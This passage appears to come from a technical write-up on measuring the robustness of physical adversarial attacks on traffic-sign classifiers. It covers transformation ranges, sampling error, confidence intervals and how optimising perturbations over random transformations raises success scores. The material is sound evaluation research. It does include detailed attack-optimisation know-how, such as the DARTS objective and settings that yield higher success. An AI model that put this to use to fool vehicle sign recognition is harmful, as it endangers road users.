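The order of the three changes can affect the result. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have the values 0.9 and 0.5, the brightness change adds 0.15, and the resizing averages the two pixels. Brightening first gives 1 (after clipping) and 0.65, which average 0.825. Averaging first gives 0.7, which brightening raises to 0.85. The difference is small here, but two programs with the same transformations and settings can produce different copies if they apply the transformations in different orders.

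A combined test is also harder to pass than three separate ones. A pattern might survive a tilt with some loss of contrast, and narrowly survive a brighter image, but fail when both changes are applied. Kurakin and colleagues changed one thing at a time, so they could see which kind of change weakened the attack. SPAS doesn't provide that information, but its conditions are closer to those on a road, where angle, light and distance vary together.

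### How far each transformation goes

The program draws the random values for each transformation from a set range. The table lists the published ranges. The first row gives the settings that Sitawarin and colleagues used when making their attacks.

| Test | View | Brightness | Size | Noise, blur and colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sitawarin and colleagues, traffic signs | Perspective setting 0.07 | Brightness setting 0.15 | Range not stated | None |
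| Athalye and colleagues, flat images | Rotation within the picture up to 22.5° either way; any shift that keeps the image in the frame | Add −0.05 to 0.05 | Scale 0.9 to 1.4 | Random noise with a standard deviation of 0 to 0.1 |
| Athalye and colleagues, 3D-printed objects | Any rotation; shift of −0.05 to 0.05 | Add −0.15 to 0.15; multiply by 0.5 to 2 | Camera distance 2.5 to 3.0 | The same noise; each colour channel shifted by up to 0.15 and multiplied by 0.7 to 1.3 |
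| Feng and colleagues, traffic signs | Turn about the vertical axis up to 50° either way; crop errors up to 3.125% | Gamma exponent 1/3.5 to 3.5 | Viewing distance varies, range not stated | Gaussian blur, 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels wide |

Sitawarin and colleagues do not give units for 0.07 and 0.15. Their pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the brightness change adds a constant, so 0.15 is probably the largest amount it can add or subtract. The perspective setting, 0.07, could be the furthest a corner may move as a share of the image's width, which would be about 2 pixels in an image 32 pixels wide, but this is a guess. Anyone reproducing the score should take the definitions from the code in Princeton University's repository, which has one file for the random perspective change and another for the parameters.

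The paper also does not list separate ranges for scoring. It describes the same kinds of random transformation for making and evaluating the images, but the settings must have differed in at least one experiment. Sitawarin and colleagues set both numbers to zero while making the attacks, and the finished images still had a deterioration rate of 80 percent, so the scoring transformations must have stayed on.

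A perspective setting of 0.07 means different things in different software libraries. *RandomPerspective*, in the machine-learning library PyTorch, takes a "degree of distortion" between 0 and 1, with a default of 0.5. *Perspective*, in the image-altering library Albumentations, takes the standard deviation of a normal distribution from which it draws the distances of the corners. With a standard deviation of 0.07, about one distance in three would be greater than 0.07, whereas a maximum of 0.07 would allow none.

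PyTorch's function also has a default probability of 0.5, so it leaves half of all images unchanged. Computing SPAS with this default would give half the copies no perspective change and would probably move the score closer to VAS.

Angles in degrees can describe different motions. The 22.5° in Athalye and colleagues' flat test is a rotation within the picture, like a crooked poster, and does not make the image narrower. The 50° in Feng and colleagues' test is a turn about the vertical axis, like seeing the sign from the side of the road, and makes a distant sign look only 64 percent as wide as from the front.

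The brightness ranges are easier to compare by their effect on a mid-grey pixel with a value of 0.5. In Athalye and colleagues' flat test, its value can range from 0.45 to 0.55. In DARTS, it stays between 0.35 and 0.65 if the largest constant is 0.15. With Feng and colleagues' gamma correction, it can range from 0.09 to 0.82, more than seven times the width of the first range.

For this reason, nobody can rank attacks by scores from different papers. An attack that works at every viewing angle up to 30° and fails at every wider one would score 100 percent if a program drew angles evenly up to 22.5° either way. The same image would score 75 percent with a limit of 40° and 60 percent with a limit of 50°. The gap between Athalye and colleagues' scores and Feng and colleagues' may come from the ranges, the classifiers or the permitted changes to the image. A fair comparison would run both attacks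 against one classifier with the same transformations.

How often each value is drawn matters as well as the limits. A car that will pass a sign 3 metres to its side sees the sign at an angle of about 7° from 25 metres away, 17° from 10 metres and 31° from 5 metres. A program that draws angles evenly up to 50° either way makes 38 percent of its copies at angles beyond 31°, which this car would meet only in the last 5 metres. The score would be a fair average over the chosen angles, but not over the frames the car's camera records.

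### Checking the ranges on clean images

One way to check a transformation range is to apply the same transformations to clean images. If the classifier can no longer recognise an ordinary stop sign, its label for the adversarial copy is weak evidence about the attack. The attack may have failed because of the distortion, and a success matters little in practice if the car would have misread an unaltered sign in the same position.

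Feng and colleagues published this check for ten signs, each under 100 random transformations. The clean stop sign kept its label in 92 percent of them. The other nine signs ranged from 73 to 100 percent, and the average over all ten was 94.6 percent. Most signs stayed readable even though the transformation ranges look wide.

The clean results also give a baseline for the attack scores. A stop sign altered to pass as a 30 km/h limit had a transform-robustness of 86 percent, only 6 points below the unaltered sign's 92 percent. The lowest clean score, 73 percent, was for the sign marking the end of an overtaking restriction. Nine attacks that tried to make other signs pass for it averaged 72.9 percent, so under these transformations the classifier mistook the altered signs for it about as often as it recognized the genuine one.

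In Athalye and colleagues' flat test, the classifier's accuracy on clean images under the transformations was 70.0 percent. The same classifier reaches only 78.0 percent on ordinary ImageNet pictures, so the transformations account for roughly 8 of the 30 percentage points of error. Accuracy varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of 36.4 points. The classifier recognised some pictures under nearly all transformations and others under very few.

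An attack's score can exceed clean accuracy. In that test, the classifier mislabelled the adversarial images more reliably than it correctly labelled the clean ones. Athalye and colleagues had optimised the adversarial images for exactly these transformations.

A team can also use clean images to set the ranges. When Feng and colleagues moved from traffic signs to CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures of animals and vehicles, they narrowed the transformations until the clean pictures kept their labels in more than 50 percent of draws on average. They reduced the maximum rotation about the vertical axis from 50° to 10° in either direction and removed the lighting changes entirely. The 50 percent threshold is lenient, since it allows the transformations to change the labels of nearly half the clean copies. Without lighting changes, the score also cannot show whether an attack would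 still work on a cloudy day.

The classifier's training partly determines how wide the ranges can be. Sitawarin and colleagues trained theirs on 86,000 images, many of them made by randomly changing the perspective, brightness and colour of images in the original training set. This training on similarly distorted ordinary signs helps to explain why the classifier recognised real signs so consistently. A classifier without it might fail on clean signs under the same settings, and its SPAS would then partly reflect that failure.

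A range can pass the check and still be unrealistic, because very mild transformations pass easily. As the ranges shrink towards zero, SPAS approaches VAS. The check can detect a range that is too wide, but finding out whether a range is too narrow requires photographs of real signs. Logos and blank signs have no correct label to keep, so the team has to run the check on genuine traffic signs and use the same ranges for the attacks.

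## How many random transformations a reliable score needs

Even with fixed ranges, a score depends on which transformations the program draws, so ten new draws for the same image could give a different SPAS. The studies publish averages, counts and sometimes spreads. Unless credited to a source, the standard errors, intervals and sample sizes below are new calculations from those numbers.

### The error in one image's score

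Every adversarial image has a true rate p, the share of hits it would get over an endless series of draws. A single draw counts as 1 for a hit, with probability p, or 0 for a miss. A hit lies 1 − p above the average and a miss lies p below it, so the variance of one draw is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Averaging n independent draws divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the score and the true rate:

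Standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The table gives it in percentage points.

| True rate | 10 draws | 100 draws | 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15.8 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 12.6 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 2.2 | 0.7 |

Halving the error in a score takes four times as many random transformations. With only ten, an image with a true success rate of 80 percent gets a perfect score 11 percent of the time and a score of 60 percent or less 12 percent of the time, so two equally good images can score 40 points apart.

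Nobody knows p before the test, so it helps to have a number of draws that works for any p. Hoeffding's inequality provides one. It limits the probability that the score misses the true rate by e or more to 2·exp(−2ne²). Setting this limit to a and solving for n gives

n = ln(2/a) / (2e²)

For 95 percent confidence that the score is within 10 percentage points of the true success rate, Hoeffding's inequality requires 185 random draws. Getting within 5 points requires 738 draws, and within 1 point requires 18,445. With ten draws, the inequality guarantees only that the score is within 43 points of the true rate, at the same confidence.

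The guarantee holds for every true rate, so it usually requires more draws than necessary. The normal approximation assumes that repeated scores follow a bell curve, with 95 percent of them within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. Keeping the error within 5 points then requires 385 draws in the worst case, when the true rate is 50 percent, and 246 when it is 80 percent.

### What a perfect score means

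After the test, the simplest interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the score used as the estimate of p. This fails for a perfect score, because 1 − p is then estimated as zero and the interval has no width. An image with a true success rate of 95 percent succeeds in ten out of ten trials about 60 percent of the time, and the interval would then wrongly put its true rate at exactly 100 percent.

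Larger samples reduce the problem but do not remove it at once. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a position paper on testing language models, reports that 95 percent intervals of this kind contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time with 100 data points. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation.)

The Clopper-Pearson interval contains the true rates that could plausibly have produced the observed number of hits. Its lower end is the rate at which that many hits or more would occur only 2.5 percent of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which that many or fewer would. For ten hits out of ten, the lower end solves p¹⁰ = 0.025, which gives 69 percent.

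| Hits | Score | 95% Clopper-Pearson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 44% to 97% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| 800 of 1,000 | 80% | 77% to 82% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 69% to 100% |
| 100 of 100 | 100% | 96% to 100% |
| 1,000 of 1,000 | 100% | 99.6% to 100% |

Any one of the images that Sitawarin and colleagues show with a SPAS of 100 percent could have a true success rate of about 70 percent.

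Clopper-Pearson intervals contain the true rate at least 95 percent of the time, but they are often wider than necessary. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* recommends two alternatives, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian one. For ten hits out of ten, both have a lower bound of about 72 percent if the Bayesian interval assumes beforehand that all true rates are equally likely, so the choice of method matters far less than the number of draws.

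### The average over many images

The average for a set of images varies for two reasons: the images differ in their true rates, and each image's score includes some luck from its draws. Let σ² be the variance of the true rates, N the number of images and n the number of draws for each. If the images are independent,

Variance of the average = (σ² + E[p(1 − p)]/n) / N

where E[p(1 − p)] is the average variance of a single draw. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the same formula for tests of language models, with questions in place of images and repeated answers in place of draws. More draws reduce only the second term, so they stop helping once that term is much smaller than the first. In Miller's example, the true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. Four answers per question halve the variance compared with one answer, and no number of answers can cut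 it by more than two thirds. By the same formula, ten answers cut it by 60 percent.

Athalye and colleagues made 200 adversarial objects in simulation by giving each of ten 3D models, including a turtle, a sofa and a taxi, a separate surface pattern for each of 20 random target classes. They scored every object on 100 random views. The average score was 83.4 percent, and the standard deviation between objects was 21.7 points. Most objects scored high and a few scored very low. The standard error of the average is 21.7/√200, or 1.5 points.

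To predict the error for other numbers of draws, the observed variance has to be split into its two parts. For true rates with an average of μ, E[p(1 − p)] equals μ(1 − μ) − σ². Here μ(1 − μ) is 0.1384 and the observed variance is 0.217², or 0.0471, so

0.0471 = σ² + (0.1384 − σ²)/100

This gives a σ² of 0.0462, so the true rates have a standard deviation of 21.5 points. Almost all the observed spread is real. The remaining 0.0923 is the average variance of one draw.

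| Draws per object | Copies in total | Error of the average | Typical error of one object's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 2.6 points | 30.4 points |
| 10 | 2,000 | 1.7 points | 9.6 points |
| 100 | 20,000 | 1.5 points | 3.0 points |
| 1,000 | 200,000 | 1.5 points | 1.0 point |

Going from ten draws per object to 100 reduces the error of the average by less than a tenth. Adding objects helps much more. With 2,000 copies in total, 100 draws for each of 20 objects would give an error of 4.9 points, while one draw for each of 2,000 objects would give 0.8 points. But making another adversarial image or object usually takes far more work than scoring an existing one again.

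The error is 1.5 points when the average is used as an estimate for other objects and target classes of the same sort. For these 200 objects alone, the error is 0.2 points, because it comes only from the random choice of transformations.

### Ranking single images

Ten random transformations per image can be enough to estimate a set's average success rate but too few to rank the images in it. If two images have true success rates of 80 and 90 percent and each is scored on ten separate draws, the better image scores higher 62 percent of the time, they tie 21 percent of the time, and the worse image scores higher 16 percent of the time. With 100 draws each, the better image scores higher about 97 percent of the time.

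A ranking's usefulness also depends on how much the images' true success rates differ. Among the 3D objects, the true rates have a standard deviation of 21.5 points and ten draws would add a typical error of 9.6 points, so a ranking would still separate strong objects from weak ones. The true rates of the flat images that Athalye and colleagues tested varied much less, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. Ten draws would add a typical error of 5.7 points, which is larger than that spread, so the ranking would mostly reflect chance. They used 1,000 draws per image, which reduces this error to 0.6 points.

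### Attacks that share a source image

The formula for the average assumes the images are independent, but attacks made from the same picture have a lot in common. If a logo's colours are hard to turn into any traffic sign, all 20 attacks on it may do badly. All the attacks in DARTS come from just 22 traffic-sign images, seven logos and 18 custom designs.

The next table shows how much the independence assumption matters. The last two columns give upper limits, which apply if each attack, or each source image, either always succeeds or always fails.

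| Attack set | SPAS | Error if all copies are independent | Error if all attacks are independent | Error if only source images are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 36.65% | 0.7 points | up to 2.3 points | up to 10.3 points |
| Logos | 65.07% | 1.3 points | up to 4.0 points | up to 18.0 points |
| Custom signs | 18.72% | 0.9 points | up to 2.9 points | up to 9.2 points |

The set averages alone are not enough to work out how far below these limits the true errors are. The error of 1.5 points for the 3D objects is probably also too small, because the 200 objects have only ten shapes. If all 20 attacks on a shape did equally well, the error would be 6.9 points.

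Feng and colleagues publish individual scores for 90 black-box attacks, covering ten signs with nine target classes each. The scores average 75.3 percent overall, but 87.0 percent for attacks on the 30 km/h sign and only 48.2 percent for attacks on the yield sign. Feng and colleagues explain that triangular signs are difficult because the attack has to overcome the difference in shape, and the target sign may not fit inside the triangle.

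Treating the 90 attacks as independent gives a standard error of 2.2 points. Averaging the nine attacks on each sign and calculating the error from the ten averages gives 3.7 points, two thirds more. The size of this increase varies between tests. On real data from language models, Miller found that allowing for related questions raised the standard error by 10 percent on one reading test and tripled it on another.

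A simple way to allow for shared sources is to resample whole source images, a method called the cluster bootstrap. For the traffic signs in DARTS, it would work like this:

1. Draw 22 source images at random from the 22, with replacement, so that some come up more than once and others not at all.
2. For each image drawn, include all its attacks and all their transformed copies, as many times as the image came up.
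3. Calculate SPAS for this new set.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and use the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results as the interval.

Resampling single attacks or copies would break up the groups and make the interval too narrow. Resampling by source is the correct method, but it is also unreliable with very few sources. Seven logos allow only 1,716 different selections, and the intervals tend to be too narrow. Adding more logos can fix this, but adding more draws per image cannot. Resampling by source also ignores that attacks with the same target class may resemble each other.

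Miller considers resampling unnecessary for a plain average because a formula gives the clustered standard error directly. If every source has the same number of attacks, the formula gives almost the same standard error as averaging within each source first.

### Why the highest scores are too high

An attacker who plans to print a few signs will pick the images with the highest scores, but some of those images scored well by luck. If 100 images all have a true success rate of 80 percent, about 11 of them will score ten out of ten by chance. Among 440 images with a true rate of 70 percent, about 12 will. On new random transformations, these perfect scorers would average 80 and 70 percent, respectively.

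A team that prints the 11 images with perfect scores and then measures 80 percent success on the road might blame the simulation for the 20-point drop, even if the simulation was exactly right.

The excess is smaller when the images' true rates differ widely, because a high score is then more likely to reflect a high true rate. If the true rates are spread like those of the 3D objects, images with ten hits out of ten have an average true rate of about 97 percent.

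The remedy is to score the chosen images again on new random transformations and report only the second result, because an average of the two would still include some of the luck from the first. An image that succeeds under 80 percent of transformations has a 1.2 percent chance of a perfect score in both of two separate sets of ten, and almost no chance of succeeding in 100 out of 100.

For each combination of 3D object and target class, Athalye and colleagues tried four settings, chose one using 100 held-out transformations, and then drew another 100 for the final evaluation.

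A pass mark can create the same bias. The white-box method of Feng and colleagues returns the last attack that passed its 80 percent mark. With 100 draws, an attack with a true success rate of 78 percent passes more than a quarter of the time. The method tests one attack after another, so it has many chances to accept one that passed by luck. Unless Feng and colleagues rescored the final attacks, their published average of 80.6 percent for attacks that passed is probably slightly too high.

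Choosing when to stop training can also favour a lucky result. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, trained a network to design patches that follow the edge of a traffic sign. They report the lowest and highest success rates over 100 rounds of training, such as 31.44 and 84.09 percent against one classifier. Most of the increase probably comes from real learning. But the highest rate is from a round picked for its result on the same 265 images used to score it, and a rate at that level already has a standard error of 2.2 points. Testing the chosen round on a second set of images would give a fairer figure.

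### Comparing two attacks

Suppose attack A has a true rate of 80 percent on a certain clean image and attack B has one of 75 percent. If each gets its own 100 draws, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.80 · 0.20/100 + 0.75 · 0.25/100) = 5.9 points

This is larger than the difference itself. A more precise comparison applies the same 100 transformations to both images. An extreme angle or a very dark copy then tends to hurt both attacks, and its effect largely cancels out. Only the draws in which one attack succeeds and the other fails affect the difference. If A alone succeeds in 8 percent of draws and B alone in 3 percent, the standard error is

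√((0.08 + 0.03 − 0.05²)/100) = 3.3 points

The team would need about 166 shared draws for the 5-point difference to equal 1.96 standard errors, compared with 534 draws for each attack if the draws were separate. The team can share draws simply by saving the list of random values or by using the same random seed for both attacks.

Both attacks on an image should be tested with the same random transformations, but each new image should get a new set. If a program applied the same ten transformations to every image, an unusually mild batch would raise all the scores, and adding more images would not average out the error.

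Miller recommends the same approach for language models that answer the same questions. In one of Miller's examples, the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5. By Miller's formula, using the differences then halves the variance, although the paper gives a reduction of one third. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the method to more than two models and to related questions, which would correspond to several attacks on the same source images. One approach it describes assumes that scores are equally similar within every group. It calls this an approximation when some groups are much more uniform than others, and suggests comparing the result with Miller's clustered formula.

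Small published differences are hard to judge without such a comparison. Some of the settings Sitawarin and colleagues tried while tuning their attack have SPAS values about one point apart, or roughly 40 hits among 3,920 copies. Feng and colleagues compared two ways of choosing which part of a sign to alter, and got averages of 77.8 and 76.4 percent over the same 1,806 combinations of starting sign and target class. If the two sets of results are treated as independent samples, the difference of 1.4 points has a standard error of 0.6 points. Pairing the results would probably reduce this error, but accounting for the fact that the combinations share 43 starting signs could increase it again.

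### Rates close to 0 or 100 percent

Measuring very rare results takes many random draws. If an image has no failures in n draws, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence, because a higher rate would produce at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time. Showing that an image fails less than 1 percent of the time therefore takes about 300 draws without a failure, and showing a rate below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000. The same numbers apply to showing that an attack almost never succeeds.

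In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and Teh (2018) adapt multi-level splitting, a method for estimating much smaller probabilities. It divides a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For an adversarial image, the program could first keep the 10% of transformations that bring the image closest to losing the target class. It would then generate variations of those, keep the closest 10% again, and repeat until the label changes. If this takes four stages, the estimated failure rate is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. They report accurate estimates on benchmark problems, and their method can handle larger networks than formal verification, which tries to prove that no failure exists.

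SPAS will rarely need such precision, because the team chooses the transformation ranges by judgement, and slightly wider ranges could change a failure rate of one in 10,000 by a large factor.

### How many draws to use

Published studies use from one to 1,000 draws per image. Ji and colleagues count each of their 265 test images once. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025), which describes an attack that uses infrared light to change how a sign's colours appear on camera, also counts each image once, with 150 German traffic-sign images for each of nine classes. One count per image can work well for an average, because the images are separate photographs that already differ in light and angle, but it reveals almost nothing about how reliably any one image works.

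| Study | Images or objects scored | Draws for each | Error of one score at a true rate of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitawarin and colleagues, SPAS | 140 to 1,000 per set | 10 | 12.6 points |
| Sitawarin and colleagues, charts of selected images | A few examples | 100 | 4.0 points |
| Athalye and colleagues, flat images | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.3 points |
| Athalye and colleagues, simulated 3D objects | 200 | 100 | 4.0 points |
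| Feng and colleagues, black-box attacks | 1,806 | 100 | 4.0 points |
| *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* | 1,350 | 1 | 40 points |
| Ji and colleagues | 265 | 1 | 40 points |

Computing time is not a good reason to stop at ten random transformations. Sitawarin and colleagues use 128 transformed copies per step for up to 3,000 steps to make each image, or up to 384,000 copies. Scoring the finished image on 1,000 copies instead of ten would add 990 more, less than 0.3 percent of that maximum.

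The last table suggests a number of draws for each purpose, at 95 percent confidence where that applies.

| Purpose | Draws per image | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Average for a set of images | 10 | More source images reduce the error much more than extra draws |
| First sorting of many images | 10 | Separates strong images from weak ones if they differ widely |
| Rescoring the chosen images | At least 100 new ones | Removes the luck of the first round and keeps the standard error at 5 points or less |
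| One image's score to within 10 points | 100, or 185 for a guarantee | Normal approximation in the worst case; Hoeffding's inequality |
| One image's score to within 5 points | 400, or 738 for a guarantee | The same two methods |
| Comparing two attacks about 5 points apart on one image | About 170 shared ones | Separate draws would take more than 500 for each attack in the example above |
| Showing that an image fails less than 1% of the time | 300 without a failure | A higher failure rate would almost certainly have produced one |
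| Measuring failure rates far below 0.1% | Multi-level splitting | Plain random draws would take many thousands of copies |

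## How optimising an image against the same transformations changes its score

Using more random draws makes a score more precise, but it doesn't show whether the attacker optimised the image against the same transformations. An attacker who knows that a test will tilt, brighten and resize an image can include those changes while making it. Sitawarin and colleagues deliberately use one family of composite transformations both to make their images and to score them, so their SPAS figures measure success under conditions the images were built for.

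### Optimising for an average

A standard targeted attack looks for an image x′, close to the clean image x, to which the classifier gives the target class T with the highest possible probability. It maximises log P(T | x′) while keeping the distance between x′ and x below a limit. EOT replaces the single image with an average over random transformations t:

maximise E[log P(T | t(x′))], keeping E[d(t(x′), t(x))] below a limit

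The distance d also compares the transformed images, so it measures the change as a camera would capture it. Athalye and colleagues calculate it in LAB, a colour space in which equal distances look like roughly equal differences to people.

The exact average would require every possible transformation, so the attack estimates it in small steps:

1. Draw a batch of random transformations.
2. Apply each one to the current adversarial image.
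3. For each copy, calculate which changes to the original pixels would make the target class more likely.
4. Average these changes over the batch, and alter the image slightly in the resulting direction.
5. Return to step 1 with a new batch.

Averaging over the transformed copies largely cancels pixel changes that help the attack in the frontal view but hurt it in tilted views. The changes that remain help in most copies.

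The attack maximises the sum of log-probabilities rather than the number of hits because a tiny pixel change usually leaves every label, and so the number of hits, unchanged, which gives no direction for the next step. Log-probabilities change smoothly, and they put most of the weight on copies that still fail. Raising the target's probability from 0.01 to 0.1 in one copy adds 2.3 to the sum, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only 0.009.

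Robustness usually requires a more visible change to the image. Athalye and colleagues note that an image needs a smaller alteration to withstand rotations of up to 30° than to withstand rotation, shifting and rescaling together. No attack can survive some distributions of transformations, such as one that replaces every pixel with a random value. EOT gives no guarantee for views outside the chosen distribution.

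### The objective in DARTS

Sitawarin and colleagues adapt EOT to signs that they can enlarge and print. They look for the change δ that minimises

c · (1/B) · Σᵢ F(τᵢ(x + M·δ)) + max(‖δ‖, L)

The first part measures how far the attack is from succeeding, and the second measures how large the change is.

- B is the number of transformed copies, normally 128, and τᵢ is the composite transformation that produces copy i.
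- M is the mask, a grid with 1 for each pixel the attack may change and 0 for the rest. For traffic signs and logos, a program finds the outline of the sign and fills it in, so the attack does not waste its changes on the background.
- F is the loss for one copy. It compares logits, the raw scores that a network calculates before turning them into probabilities. F equals the highest logit of any other class minus the logit of the target class, but never less than −K.
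- K is the confidence constant, normally 100. Once the target class leads by K, a bigger lead no longer lowers the loss.
- ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, normally the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values (the L1 norm).
- L is the floor, normally 30. Shrinking the change below this size brings no further reward.
- c, normally 3, sets the weight of success against size.

A 32 by 32 pixel image has 3,072 colour values, so the floor of 30 corresponds to an average change of about 0.01 per value, or 2.5 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. For custom signs, Sitawarin and colleagues set c and L so high that the size of the change hardly matters and only the mask limits the attack.

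This objective differs from SPAS because it rewards the size of the lead as well as the number of hits. In an invented example with four copies, pattern A leads by 60 in three copies and trails by 5 in the last, while pattern B leads by 10 in all four. With K at 100, the average loss is −43.75 for A and −10 for B, so the objective favours A although it has fewer hits. With K at 10, A's average rises to −6.25 while B's stays at −10, so the objective favours B.

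A low K matches the count more closely, but it lets the optimisation stop at narrow successes, which a slightly different angle could undo. In the DARTS tuning runs, a higher K gave a higher SPAS.

### How much the score rises

Sitawarin and colleagues compared their method with a standard attack on 1,000 random test images from the German collection. The standard attack, developed by Carlini and Wagner, optimises only the untransformed image. They adjusted its settings to raise its SPAS, mainly by making it change the images more, so it was not an especially weak baseline.

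| Attack | VAS | SPAS | Deterioration rate | Size of change (L1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attack | 97.91% | 46.74% | 52.3% | 30.45 |
| Attack optimised over transformations | 99.07% | 95.50% | 3.6% | 31.43 |

The two attacks perform almost equally well on untransformed images, but the one optimised over transformations has twice the SPAS, with a perturbation only 3 percent larger. The 49-point difference is far too large to come from the random draws, and it shows that the perturbation's pattern matters as well as its strength. However, only the higher-scoring attack was optimised over the family of transformations used for scoring, so the difference may be smaller under other conditions.

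Most of the benefit disappeared when the transformations stayed the same but the classifier changed. When Sitawarin and colleagues tested the images optimised over transformations on their second classifier, VAS was 47.77 percent and SPAS was 38.08 percent. They do not report the standard attack's results on that classifier, so it is unclear whether the optimisation also helps an attacker without white-box access.

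### Changing the attack transformations

In their tuning runs, Sitawarin and colleagues attacked the high-resolution traffic signs while varying their chosen settings, usually one at a time. The table shows the runs most relevant to the transformations and to K.

| Change to the chosen settings | VAS | SPAS | Deterioration rate | Size of change (L1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (128 copies, perspective 0.07, brightness 0.15, K = 100) | 54.34% | 36.65% | 32.6% | 37.7 |
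| 32 copies | 54.59% | 32.08% | 41.2% | 35.4 |
| 512 copies | 46.43% | 37.81% | 18.6% | 35.8 |
| Perspective 0 and brightness 0 | 31.89% | 6.26% | 80.4% | 31.9 |
| Perspective 0.03 | 44.13% | 8.88% | 79.9% | 33.2 |
| Perspective 0.15 | 51.79% | 44.88% | 13.3% | 43.7 |
| Brightness 0 | 52.55% | 34.56% | 34.2% | 36.6 |
| Brightness 0.30 | 50.26% | 39.34% | 21.7% | 39.4 |
| K = 50 | 48.21% | 28.58% | 40.7% | 32.9 |
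| K = 200 | 59.69% | 50.91% | 14.7% | 50.5 |

Perspective accounts for most of the effect. Leaving brightness changes out of the attack lowered SPAS by only 2 points, whereas reducing the perspective setting from 0.07 to 0.03 lowered it by 28. The small effect of brightness fits the earlier finding that adding a constant to every pixel weakens an attack only slightly unless pixel values are clipped.

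When images were optimised without random perspective or brightness changes, VAS fell too, from 54 to 32 percent. Enlarging and shrinking these high-resolution images already makes some attacks fail, and optimising against random perspective changes may help an attack survive that loss of detail. The fall would otherwise be surprising, because an attack that doesn't have to work on tilted and darkened copies should succeed more easily on the untransformed image.

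The deterioration rates make the benefit of using more copies look clearer than it is. Going from 128 to 512 copies cut the rate from 32.6 to 18.6 percent, but SPAS rose by only 1.2 points, which could be due to chance, while VAS fell by 8 points. If VAS had stayed at 54.34 percent, the rate would have been 30.4 percent, so most of the apparent improvement comes from attacks that no longer worked on the untransformed image. Sitawarin and colleagues describe the fall in VAS as slight and recommend 512 copies to an attacker who needs only a few signs and has enough computing time.

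### Separating robustness from size

The settings with the highest SPAS also changed the image the most. Raising the perspective setting to 0.15 increased SPAS by 8 points and made the change 16 percent larger. Raising K to 200 increased SPAS even more without making the transformations more varied, but it made the change 34 percent larger. An attacker can therefore raise the score by optimising the image for more views or by making the pattern stronger, and many settings do both.

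Two rows of the table allow a fairer comparison because their attacks are nearly the same size. The attack without random perspective or brightness has a size of 31.9 and a SPAS of 6.26 percent. The run with K at 50 has a size of 32.9 and a SPAS of 28.58 percent, even though its lower confidence constant should have been a disadvantage. Optimising against the transformations more than quadrupled the score in this comparison.

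The size of the changes alone is a poor predictor of SPAS. In another run, Sitawarin and colleagues penalised the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes, and lowered c to 0.2. The resulting changes had an L1 size of 76.7, twice that of the chosen settings, yet SPAS was only 15.09 percent. The L2 norm penalises a few strong changes more heavily than many weak ones, so it tends to spread the pattern thinly over the sign, and resampling easily removes faint changes.

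Feng and colleagues found a similar trade-off on 90 combinations of starting sign and target class. They first tried an existing black-box attack that ignores transformations, which succeeded on the untransformed image every time but had a transform-robustness of only 1.5 percent. They then required every candidate image to succeed under at least 80 percent of random transformations. The modified attack succeeded in 81 cases, but the altered area grew from 24 to 59 percent of the image, and parts of the target sign became visible. An image that looks more like a 30 km/h sign will be classified as one from more angles, so a high SPAS means little without a measure of how much the attacker changed the image.

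The 81 successful attacks had an average score of 80.01 percent, with a standard deviation of only 0.11 points. Signs vary more than that in how easy they are to attack. The scores were so close because the method searched for the smallest change that would pass and stopped as soon as it reached the passing score.

### Did the scoring range stay fixed?

All these comparisons assume that Sitawarin and colleagues scored each run with the same transformations. The scoring transformations stayed on in the run with both attack settings at zero, but in the other runs, changing the attack's range could also have changed the scoring range.

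The scoring range is unlikely to have changed along with the attack's. If it had, the images made with a perspective setting of 0.03 would have been scored under mild changes, and their SPAS should have stayed near their VAS of 44 percent, but it was 9 percent. The images made with a setting of 0.15 would have been scored under the largest changes, yet they had the lowest deterioration rate in the table. Both results make sense if the scoring range stayed at or near 0.07. The figures cannot show that it was exactly the same in every run, and Princeton University's repository leaves out some of the scripts that ran the experiments.

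On this reading, optimising a pattern against a wider range of transformations than the test used gave the best score. The pattern then had a margin at the edges of the test's range, much as a higher K gives it a margin in the logits.

### A fixed set or fresh draws

An attack can draw its transformations once and reuse them at every step, or draw new ones each time. Morgulis and colleagues describe DARTS as using a set fixed before the optimisation starts. The DARTS paper's own phrase, "predefined transformations with randomized parameters", is ambiguous and may mean only that the three types of transformation were fixed.

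Optimising for 3,000 steps against a fixed set of 128 copies uses only 128 different transformations. Morgulis and colleagues draw a new batch at every step, so a batch of 32 gives 96,000 different transformations over the same number of steps. They report similar results for batches of 32 to 256, without publishing the figures, and chose 32 to save computing time.

Rendering a new view of a 3D object takes much longer than tilting a flat picture, so Athalye and colleagues reused some views from one batch to the next. Each batch had 40 views, of which at least eight had to be new and the rest could come from the previous batch. Over 1,000 steps, this would still produce at least 8,000 different views.

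A fixed set creates a risk of overfitting, which here means that the pattern exploits peculiarities of the transformations in the set. Let S(δ) be the true success rate of a pattern over the whole distribution and S_B(δ) its success rate on B fixed transformations. For a pattern chosen in advance, the two agree on average. For the pattern δ* that does best on the fixed set, they do not:

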